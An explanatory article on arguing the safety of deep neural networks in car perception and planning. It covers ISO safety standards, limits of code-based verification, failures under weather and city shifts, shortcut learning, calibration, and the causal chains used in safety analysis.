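# Arguing the safety of deep neural networks in cars: from limited generalisation to functional insufficiencies and assurance cases

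## Neural networks in cars and the safety standards that apply to them

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. An optimisation program sets its numerical parameters using examples. Carmakers use DNNs mainly for perception, which means working out from sensor data what surrounds the vehicle, such as other cars, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs. Programmers don't write a DNN's behaviour as code, so the car industry's established methods for showing that software is safe don't suit DNNs well. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant. ISO 26262 deals with faults, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when every part works, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence. A developer who follows them must argue, with evidence, that the vehicle's remaining risk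 is not unreasonable.

### From camera frame to braking

Front-facing cameras are the most common source of input for perception, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), a literature review and industry study from Sweden. The DNN takes each camera frame, a grid of pixel values, and returns a list of detections. A detection usually has a box (the coordinates of a rectangle around the object), a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software discards detections with low scores, matches the remaining boxes from one frame to the next and often adds data from radar or from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This yields a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner, the program that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from that list, so it does not brake for a pedestrian who is missing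 from the list. Engineers call the chain from sensor to object list the perception pipeline.

Missed detections and false detections can both cause crashes. Borg and colleagues held workshops with Swedish vehicle companies, where participants discussed a detector for animals on the road. The car may hit an animal the detector misses, or brake hard for one that is not there and be hit from behind. Changing the score below which the software discards a detection mostly reduces one type of error while increasing the other.

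A DNN can also take over more of the job. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe "end-to-end" designs, in which a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. They advise against such designs because safety engineers rely on dividing a system into stable components with known functions, and an end-to-end network has no such components. The rest of this section covers the usual case, in which a network does one job inside a pipeline of ordinary software.

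### In what sense the network is a black box

Such a detector is usually trained by supervised learning, using images paired with their correct boxes and labels. An unknown function *f* assigns the correct boxes and labels to every possible image, but the developer knows its values only for the *N* images in the training set. Training chooses parameters for the network *F* so that its outputs on those images are close to the correct answers. The same parameters determine the output for any other image, but training does not check that output, so *F* may approximate *f* poorly away from the examples.

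The developer can print out every parameter of *F*, but a modern DNN may have hundreds of millions of them, and none represents a rule. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, contrast this with a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities. In one that forecasts the weather, a node can have a name like "precipitation type", and a person can check whether its links make sense. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining a DNN on the same data can produce a second network that behaves like the first but differs widely inside, so what an engineer has learned about the inside of the first may be useless for the second.

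Developers accept such a component because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of a category like "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki attempt some partial rules. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very likely a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a parked van. An object taller than eight feet is very likely not a pedestrian, but this rule does not exclude dogs or letterboxes. "Leg" and "torso" are also no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is. Partial rules are still useful for checking a network's output, but they do not form a complete specification, so a developer who needs the category has to rely on examples.

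### Three standards for three kinds of trouble

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the oldest of the three documents. The current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018). It covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, in which a system fails or does something its design did not intend. The cause may be a hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, or a software fault, such as a unit conversion error. Analysts first list the vehicle-level hazards that a malfunction could create. They rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where they could happen, and how well a driver could still prevent them. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with higher levels requiring more rigorous development. Each hazard also gets a safety goal, which engineers break down into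 requirements for the system, its hardware and its software.

All of this assumes that the function is safe as long as the vehicle carries it out as designed. ISO excluded "the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems) from the 2011 edition. That boundary makes sense for an airbag controller, where engineers know quite precisely what the right behaviour is. But a pedestrian detector can miss a person standing against a low sun even when its hardware is sound and its software has no defects.

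ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. ISO (2022) defines safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification (it overlooks people in wheelchairs, for example) or a limit on what the technology can do (the camera's image washes out in glare). It leads to a hazard when the vehicle meets a condition that activates it, which the standard calls a triggering condition. ISO lists a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs among the causes of such hazards, and notes that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

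The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is blurry. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. The car detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software kept the front half and ignored the rear, and the car drove into the rear half. If the tracker's specification covered articulated buses and the program did not meet it, the failure is a software defect under ISO 26262. If nobody had specified what the tracker should do with a vehicle that bends in the middle, it is an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because the measures against them are different.

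ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies of AI elements. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies, adding a model of what causes them in AI systems. A development project can therefore use the same document to address a flipped bit in a stored network parameter and a failure to detect a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a slightly wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies to functions that depend on awareness of a situation. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance, which ISO 21448 does not.

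According to its scope statement, ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning in general and does not go into the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. ISO judged that detailed requirements were not possible because AI has such varied uses and changes so fast. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. The vehicle-level standards still cover hazard analysis. ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

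### Why methods made for code do not reach the trained network

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software but sets no target for how often it may fail. Salay and Czarnecki describe its underlying principle as the idea that if a team develops software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. The standard defines rigour through a long list of methods, and the case for them depends on people being able to check each stage of the work against the previous one. The example below applies three of the best-known methods to a network that detects pedestrians.

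Requirement tracing links every safety requirement to the part of the design and code that fulfils it. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" links to the neural network as a whole. This link is correct but of little use to the assessor, because there is no smaller part to examine and the requirement does not define a pedestrian. The training set cannot replace the missing definition, because it is finite and not guaranteed to represent every input a specification covers, including those nobody has yet recorded.

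In a code review, colleagues read the program and look for mistakes. For a neural network, they would find a short and probably flawless program that multiplies and adds, and a very large file of numbers. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, if the logic were legible.

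Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each if-then. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the most demanding, requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the result on its own. But the code behind a typical network carries out the same operations on every frame, so a few images may run all of it. Whether the network detects a pedestrian depends on the numbers in those operations, which none of these measures examines. Tests can therefore achieve full coverage on all three measures even if the network misses a person in the road. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many of the network's internal units the tests activate, and Salay and Czarnecki regard these as a way to keep the intent of the coverage requirement.

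ISO 26262's approach to test failures also suits ordinary software better than neural networks. When ordinary software gives a wrong answer on a known input, engineers can find and remove the bug, and the standard treats every such failure as serious. A trained network normally gets some of its test images wrong. ISO 26262 accepts a small failure rate for hardware, because no one can eliminate random breakdowns, but not for software.

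### The gap analyses of ISO 26262

Before ISO addressed the question, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada made two attempts to count how much of the standard applies to machine learning. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition. They sorted the 34 that apply to single software units by whether each works for a machine-learning component as it stands, works after adaptation, or does not apply. About 40% did not apply. A typical example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a trained model. The percentage gives a naming rule the same weight as an inspection, so it is a poor measure of how much safety is lost.

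The 2018 report weights the methods. A method that ISO recommends counts once, one that it highly recommends counts twice, and the score is the weighted share of methods that remain usable, averaged over the four ASILs. Salay and Czarnecki calculate it for two situations:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
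| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A DNN that recognises pedestrians has neither a full specification nor readable internal workings, so the encouraging testing score in the second row cannot be taken alone. Only methods that work despite both obstacles can be used on it, and the table therefore implies at most 26% for verification and at most 52% for testing. The scores also reflect only whether a team could carry out a method, not whether the method would find the errors that matter.

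Borg and colleagues held six workshops and, in the summer of 2017, surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of them in the automotive sector. Their project's partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. Twenty-nine respondents agreed that verifying and validating machine-learning features was particularly difficult for their organisations, and only 10 thought their organisations well prepared. These figures deserve little weight because the survey used a convenience sample in which nobody claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The questions raised in the workshops are more informative. They included whether a DNN is a software unit or a larger component, whether a developer may treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure, with a permitted rate, and what the test coverage required by ISO 26262 should measure in a DNN. Borg and colleagues concluded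 that incremental updates to ISO 26262 would not close the gap and that new standards were needed.

These analyses are now dated. They concern the first edition of ISO 26262, and Borg and colleagues had not yet seen ISO 21448 in any form. ISO has since taken a middle course by publishing a new document, ISO/PAS 8800, that tailors and extends the old ones. Annex C contains its own gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. Annex F covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks, which is close to the first question from the Swedish workshops. Both annexes are informative, meaning that they offer guidance and impose no requirements.

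### The assurance case and the operational design domain

Because there is no list of methods that would establish a network's safety, showing that it is safe depends mainly on an assurance case, which consists of claims, the reasoning that connects them, and the supporting evidence and assumptions. When the top claim is that a system is safe, engineers call it a safety case. The idea is older than machine learning. According to Koopman and Widen, a safety case in ISO 26262 argues for functional safety, using evidence produced during development. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a safety case more broadly, as an argument that must show a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

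The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving function is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. An ODD might consist of motorways in dry weather, by day, at up to 130 km/h. A narrower ODD makes the safety case easier to write because the developer has to account for fewer situations, but only if the vehicle stays inside it. Pilots are supposed to keep their aircraft out of extreme weather, but a car without a driver has nobody to make that judgement. Koopman and Widen therefore want the definition of "safe" to include enforcement of the ODD. One of their examples is a driver-assistance system with at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, 15 injuries and one death. The common theme behind its eventual recall was that it did not enforce its ODD and did too little to keep the driver attentive.

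Safety cases run to many pages, and a reader of plain prose easily loses track of which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw the argument as a diagram. Claims, called goals, stand in rectangles. A strategy, in a parallelogram, explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and a circle, called a solution, points to a piece of evidence. Further symbols hold context, such as the ODD, and assumptions. A small invented example, written out as text and without the intermediate goals, would run:

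- Goal: within the ODD, the detector misses pedestrians no more often than its safety requirements permit.
- Strategy: argue separately for daylight, dusk and lit streets at night.
- Solution: for each light condition, results on test images that the developer kept out of training.

An assessor can accept all the test results here and still reject the argument if the operational design domain (ODD) includes rain, because the strategy has no branch for it.

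## Why a network trained on data fails on inputs it has not seen

Good test results on dry roads are weak evidence that a network will work in rain. Training reduces the network's average error on the examples a developer collected, and the usual test measures the error on more examples of the same kind. Both errors can be low even if the network often fails in conditions that are rare or missing in those examples.

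### Average loss and true risk

Training needs a loss function *L*, which gives each output of the network a number. The number is near zero if the output matches the correct answer and grows as the two move apart. For a network *F* and *N* labelled images, the optimisation program searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

R(training) = (1/N) × [L(F(x₁), y₁) + L(F(x₂), y₂) + …], summed over all N images

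Each x is an image, and each y is the set of correct boxes and labels for that image. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. But the developer wants the true risk R(operation) to be small, which is the average loss over all the frames that cars with this network will capture in use, with each kind of frame weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can compute the true risk without having all those frames.

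To see why the two differ, let R(development) be the average loss over everything the developer's recording cars could have filmed on their routes, of which the training images are a sample. Then:

R(operation) − R(training) = [R(development) − R(training)] + [R(operation) − R(development)]

The difference between R(development) and R(training) is a sampling gap. It arises because the *N* training images are only a sample and training fitted the parameters to them. More images from the same routes usually shrink the gap. A test set kept out of training can be used to estimate R(development), and therefore the gap, if the test frames are independent of the training frames. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting them at random puts near-copies of training images into the test set.

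The difference between R(operation) and R(development) is a shift gap, which arises when cars in use meet a different mix of conditions than the cars that recorded the data did. Collecting more images from the same routes does not shrink this gap, and testing on images from those routes cannot reveal it. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) made this point for driving in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. A test result applies on the road only if the training, test and operational data are independent samples from the same distribution.

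Even the true risk differs from risk in safety engineering, which is roughly how often something happens multiplied by how much harm it does. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that standard loss functions weight every example equally. Mistaking a person for road surface may then add no more to the loss than mistaking a bus for a truck. A developer can weight errors by severity or include more of the serious cases in the training data, but either can worsen performance on other cases.

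### Rare conditions

Suppose every test frame contains one pedestrian, and in 0.1% of the frames a low sun is directly behind that person. The detector misses 40% of pedestrians against the sun and 1% of the others, so its average miss rate is 0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 1%, or 1.04%. If a customer drives mostly at dawn and dusk and the sun is behind the pedestrian in 10% of frames, the miss rate becomes 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9%. That is almost five times as high, although the network and its miss rate in each condition are unchanged.

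The average also hides the problem during testing. Only 10 of 10,000 test frames show the low sun, and the detector misses about 4 of the pedestrians in those frames and about 100 in the others. Chance moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10, so 4 extra misses would not stand out in the total. In training, frames that make up 0.1% of the data also carry only 0.1% of the weight in the average loss, so getting them right reduces that loss very little.

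Willers and colleagues describe the "long tail" of driving as an enormous number of scenarios that are each improbable but may be dangerous. They note that recording these scenarios by chance would take an impractical amount of driving. Abrecht and colleagues add that the tail can be heavy, meaning that the rare events together are too probable to neglect.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. The images illustrate the imbalance, with 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, or about 51 cars for every bus. The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of returned boxes that are right with the share of real objects found. A box counts as right if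 its label is correct and its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

The most accurate detector, YOLO11m, scored 0.83 on cars, 0.64 on people and 0.62 on buses in clear weather. People and buses were both rarer than cars in the training images, but rarity cannot explain the whole gap, because people were six times as common as buses and scored only slightly higher. People are also small in the image and vary in shape, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap was due to rarity.

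### Fog, rain, snow and night

Mahin and colleagues then tested the same detectors, without retraining, on images from a second public dataset, ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The table gives each detector's average precision on clear BDD100K test images, averaged over the four classes, and the percentage by which it fell in each condition.

| Detector | Clear | Lost in fog | Lost in rain | Lost in snow | Lost at night |
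|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. YOLO11m found 55% of people in clear daylight but only 36% at night. DETR's larger declines are weak evidence about its design, because it already performed poorly in clear weather.

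The class averages are uncertain because trucks and buses each count for a quarter of the score, yet the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. With cars and people alone, YOLO11m's loss at night is about 27%, half the figure in the table. The small loss in fog is also doubtful, because the fog images contain only 23 buses and YOLO11m scored higher on them than on buses in clear weather, while its score on people fell by 10%. The ACDC images also differ in roads and cameras as well as weather, and each detector was trained only once, so the effect of chance is unknown. The safest conclusion is that people are harder to detect at night, since the test included 829 of them and all five detectors lost at least a third of their score.

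A change of camera can by itself cause a shift in the input data. Abrecht and colleagues list different sensor types, image processing and ageing sensors among the sources of such shifts. Because of their study design, Mahin and colleagues cannot separate the effects of these factors from those of the weather.

### A new city

Cities differ in their road layout, the look of their buildings and sometimes the side of the road on which people drive. Most measurements use nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left.

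In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks for several tasks on the Singapore drives only and tested them in Boston. They compared these networks with the same designs trained on both cities. The object detector scored 10.2 out of 100 when trained on Singapore alone and 16.5 when trained on both cities. A segmentation network, which marks regions such as road on a map seen from above, scored 43.5 and 76.0 respectively. A planner's collision rate was 0.44% when trained on Singapore alone and 0.37% when trained on both.

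These differences overstate the effect of geography because the networks trained on both cities also had more than twice as much data (28,130 samples, compared with 12,435 for Singapore alone). The comparison therefore mixes the shift gap with the sampling gap, and separating them would require two training sets of equal size.

Qian and colleagues' own method suggests that appearance accounts for part of the shift. They used an image generator to repaint Singapore scenes in the style of Boston without moving the lanes or vehicles, and trained on these images before the real ones. The detector's score in Boston rose from 10.2 to 13.1. When they described Singapore's style to the generator instead, the score reached only 11.2. The lanes and vehicles were the same in both cases, so the difference between 11.2 and 13.1 comes from appearance. Segmentation rose to 50.8, still far below 76.0.

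Reported performance losses for end-to-end networks that plan a path range from moderate to extreme. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) at New York University trained a planner on one nuScenes city and tested it on recorded drives from the other. They measured error as the average distance over three seconds between the planned positions and the human driver's. The planner trained in Boston had an error of 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. When the planner was trained in Singapore, its error rose only mildly, from 0.87 metres in Singapore to 1.11 metres in Boston.

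*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for another planner, SparseDrive, also trained only in Boston. Its error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The two planners had almost the same error in Boston, but in Singapore SparseDrive's error roughly doubled while the other planner's grew tenfold. A developer could not have predicted from the Boston results alone which planner would do better in Singapore.

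### Cues that only happen to correlate

Shortcut learning may partly explain why a planner has trouble in a new city. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. A planner trained in Boston could learn either to keep right or to follow the direction of its lane, because both rules produce the same path there. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the two rules would put the car on opposite sides of the road.

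*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows a simulated example of this failure. Two vehicles controlled by a policy trained in Boston approach each other on a Singapore street. Both drift to their right, into the opposing lane, and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. This is a single illustrated scene, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

Driving policies can avoid this shortcut. *TerraZero* (2026) describes policies that learn by self-play, in which simulated vehicles practise among copies of themselves without human examples. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for one whose training maps included Singapore. The paper attributes this to a reward for progress along the road and to random variation of the vehicle dynamics. That is plausible, since such a reward favours following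 the lane whichever side it is on, whereas a planner that imitates Boston drivers has no such reward.

A test can also contain shortcuts. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), from the supplier Bosch and the University of Lübeck, looked for one in NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates a four-second driving plan from 0 to 100 for collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road. They took DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner, and replaced its images of the current scene with stored image features from earlier drives at the same place. These features capture the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not the current vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights. The planner still received the car's own speed, acceleration and route command.

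DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras, 91.1 with memories instead of cameras, and 72.9 with neither. Löwens and colleagues found two reasons why replacing cameras with memories lowered the score so little. The car's initial speed and acceleration often reveal that the human driver had already begun to brake, so the planner only has to keep braking. The version with memories also drove more cautiously, which avoids many conflicts within four seconds. On Bench2Drive, where each route starts from a standstill, lasts longer and requires the car to deal with other traffic, the score fell from 61.0 with cameras to 34.7 with memories.

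A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that a planner reacts to traffic, although the Bench2Drive result suggests that DrivoR does use its cameras. Löwens and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested DrivoR there on NAVSIM's second version. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, which is evidence against the idea that it had memorised Pittsburgh's streets. This is only limited reassurance about how it would drive in new cities, because other American cities remained in the training data and memories did almost as well as cameras on this version too (45.0 against 46.7).

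An older planner, AD-MLP, shows how average results can hide a shortcut that fails in selected scenes. It plans from the car's own motion and the route command, without cameras. *RoCA* (2025) lists AD-MLP's nuScenes results next to those of PARA-Drive, which uses cameras. On the full validation set, both planners had an average error of 0.66 metres, with collision rates of 0.28% for AD-MLP and 0.26% for PARA-Drive. On a targeted subset of the scenes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 1.40% and PARA-Drive's was 0.24%.

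### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Shortcuts are possible because the training data do not determine a single function. Many parameter settings give nearly the same loss on the training images and nearly the same score on a test set from the same source, but can produce different outputs on other inputs. Researchers call this underspecification. It matters for safety because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, two networks with equal performance may have entirely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

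Naeinian and colleagues give clear examples. They used the same planner with different backbones, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Developers usually pretrain a backbone on a large image collection before they train the planner. Swin is a backbone pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection. I-JEPA is a self-supervised method that trains a network without labels to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. A frozen backbone keeps its pretrained parameters while the planner trains, whereas a fine-tuned backbone's parameters continue to change. Each table cell gives the error in metres and the collision rate.

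| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, ImageNet | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% | 0.87 m, 0.58% | 1.11 m, 0.62% |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.59 m, 0.29% | 3.61 m, 5.00% | 0.73 m, 0.37% | 5.60 m, 3.49% |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet, frozen | 0.60 m, 0.34% | 5.87 m, 1.76% | 0.70 m, 0.31% | 0.78 m, 0.57% |
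| Small I-JEPA, driving images, square input, fine-tuned | 0.63 m, 0.31% | 3.93 m, 3.22% | 0.73 m, 0.46% | 0.62 m, 0.25% |
| Small I-JEPA, driving images, wide input, frozen | 0.79 m, 0.65% | 0.95 m, 0.49% | 2.50 m, 3.74% | 3.50 m, 6.53% |

After training in Singapore, the large and small fine-tuned I-JEPA models both had an error of 0.73 metres there. In Boston, the large model's error was 5.60 metres and the small model's was 0.62 metres. Swin and the large frozen I-JEPA had the same error in Boston and almost the same error in Singapore, but Swin's collision rate in Singapore was more than three times as high.

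These planners differ in their pretraining, so they show underspecification only in a loose sense. A strict test would be to train one design several times, changing only the random starting values, and compare the copies in a new city. But the practical problem is the same, because a developer who chose among the first four backbones by their results in the training city would be choosing almost at random for the other city.

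### Whether large pretrained vision models narrow the gap

A backbone pretrained on millions of varied images might depend less on the peculiarities of one city. Naeinian and colleagues report that self-supervised pretraining can reduce the gap in error between cities. In their main example, the error of the small I-JEPA with wide input grew by a factor of 1.20 from Boston to Singapore, compared with 9.77 for Swin.

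The other results in the table are less encouraging. The same backbone did badly after training in Singapore, even when tested in Singapore. The large I-JEPA with ImageNet pretraining is a much bigger network, but its error still grew sixfold or more from Boston to Singapore. The ratio of the two errors can also make a weak planner look good. One version with DINOv2, another widely used self-supervised backbone, had a ratio of 1.03 from Singapore to Boston because its error was 3.69 metres in Singapore and 3.80 metres in Boston.

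The successful backbone was pretrained on driving images from nuScenes, which consists of drives in the two cities under test. If the pretraining covered both cities, the backbone had already processed unlabelled images of the "unseen" one. On NAVSIM, which covers four cities, self-supervised pretraining raised the scores of planners trained in a single city by up to 4%, a useful but modest gain.

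Large models can also label training data. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026), SAM3, a large pretrained vision model, labelled unannotated recordings of bad weather. Training a small YOLOv8 detector on these labels substantially improved its performance in such weather, because the recordings added conditions missing from its training data. This narrows the shift between training and driving conditions, but gives no protection in conditions that nobody has recorded.

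### Small changes to the input

Weather and geography change an image a great deal, but a network can also fail when a familiar image changes only slightly, in ways a person would not notice or would ignore. Abrecht and colleagues call this brittleness and define it as a large change in the prediction when the input changes but its meaning does not.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a small change to an image can make a network fail. Suppose that, near a given image, the network's raw score for "stop sign" behaves like a weighted sum of one million pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001. Someone changes every pixel by 0.004, about one step of brightness, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 4. If the score was 2 before, the usual conversion into a confidence gives 88% before the change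 and 12% after it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.004. So a network that is stable under ordinary camera noise can still fail under a deliberate change that is no larger.

Researchers call such deliberate changes adversarial examples. An attacker doesn't need access to the car's computer, because a printed patch in the scene can have a similar effect. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes a network miss a stop sign, so the car fails to stop. Willers and colleagues consider patches the more practical threat, since one object beside the road can affect every car that passes.

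Ordinary driving also changes the image slightly, through light, sensor noise or a small rotation of the view. One symptom is flicker, in which a detector finds an object in one video frame, loses it in the next and finds it again. The tracking software then has to determine whether the object is real. Neither Bosch paper measures how often this happens on the road. The early measurements used clear images that had been artificially damaged. Mahin and colleagues cite the Robust Detection Benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues, in which detectors lost much of their accuracy on such images.

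Training a network on altered images can help it handle them, but Abrecht and colleagues note that training against adversarial examples can lower accuracy on normal images or reduce robustness to other kinds of image damage.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

These failures would matter less if a network's confidence fell whenever its accuracy did. The rest of the system could then rely more on radar or slow the car down. The usual confidence score comes from a function called softmax, which turns the raw scores of the known classes into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax has no category for "none of these". Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooter riders, who are missing from many datasets. A detector would generally classify them as pedestrians.

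There is also a mathematical reason to distrust softmax far from the training data in networks built from rectified linear units, a common type of unit. Such networks are piecewise linear, so if an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, the difference between the two highest raw scores eventually changes at a constant rate. It can then be written as *at* + *b*, where *t* is the distance travelled. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−(at + b)). A difference of 2 gives 88%, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and if *a* is positive the confidence approaches 100% as the distance grows. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that the confidence of such networks can become arbitrarily high in this way. Real camera images are only a finite distance from the training data, so the proof identifies a possible failure without establishing how often it occurs.

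Mahin and colleagues measured how closely object detectors' confidence matches their accuracy in bad weather and at night. They grouped the detectors' boxes by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of boxes that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of boxes in each group, and a perfect score is 0. DETR's error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, and Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.022 in every condition.

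YOLO11m's calibration error at night was 0.014, lower than in clear weather, but its average precision fell by more than half. The low calibration error makes YOLO look better than it is, because the measure covers only the boxes a detector returns and leaves out pedestrians it misses entirely. A large number of boxes with very low confidence can also dominate the weighted average. Because the measure uses absolute differences, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

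Too little confidence is also dangerous, because the software discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, an unfinished and only partly evaluated project, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) chose the threshold for a YOLOv8x detector on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Day and night images both came from BDD100K, so this comparison avoids the change of dataset that complicates Mahin and colleagues' results. Lowering the threshold brought night-time misses back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

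## How a generalisation failure is treated in safety analysis

A detector may miss more people at night, but a miss can be harmless if the person is far from the road, the next frame shows them clearly, or the radar registers them. Safety analysts therefore trace how a weakness in the network could lead to an injury and estimate how often that would happen. ISO 21448 provides the basic chain of cause and effect, which researchers have extended back to the causes of the network's weakness. They also consider how long an error lasts, because a car can usually cope with one wrong frame but not with a long run of them.

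### From a gap in the training data to a collision

Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop but looks unlike any sign in the training data. With invented details for the later steps, the chain is:

- Root cause: the training images contain no signs of this design.
- Insufficiency: the network does not recognise such signs reliably.
- Triggering condition: the car approaches one of them.
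- Output insufficiency: the network's list of detections contains no stop sign.
- Failed compensation: the car's stored map lacks the sign too, and no other check catches the omission.
- Hazardous behaviour: the car enters the junction without stopping.
- Harm: a vehicle on the crossing road hits the car and injures the people inside.

Most such chains end before anyone is harmed. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires a stop, the car stops anyway. Even if the car fails to stop, the junction may be empty. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, add that other people can prevent the harm, for example if a driver ahead speeds up or changes lane.

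The analysis starts with the vehicle's behaviour. Under Clause 6 of ISO 21448, engineers list the hazardous behaviours, rate how severe and how controllable each is, and set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum crash rate for each class of injury. For any hazard above the lowest ratings, Clause 7 requires them to look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause it.

### Different names for the same steps

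Several research groups have developed their own versions of this chain for neural networks, and their terms overlap in confusing ways. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) presents a version from Volkswagen and the supplier Valeo. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts an older model of how faults in computer systems lead to failures. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call their version STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model.

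| Step | ISO 21448 and Abrecht and colleagues | Sämann and colleagues | Burton | STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Safety concern (Abrecht and colleagues only) | Inherited or acquired reason | Cause | No separate term |
| Weakness in the network | Functional insufficiency | DNN insufficiency | Insufficiency | Functional insufficiency |
| What activates it | Triggering condition | Triggering event | Triggering condition | Triggering condition |
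| Wrong output | Output insufficiency | Error | Error | Hazardous error sequence |
| Result | Hazardous behaviour | Failure | Safety-related failure | Hazardous behaviour |

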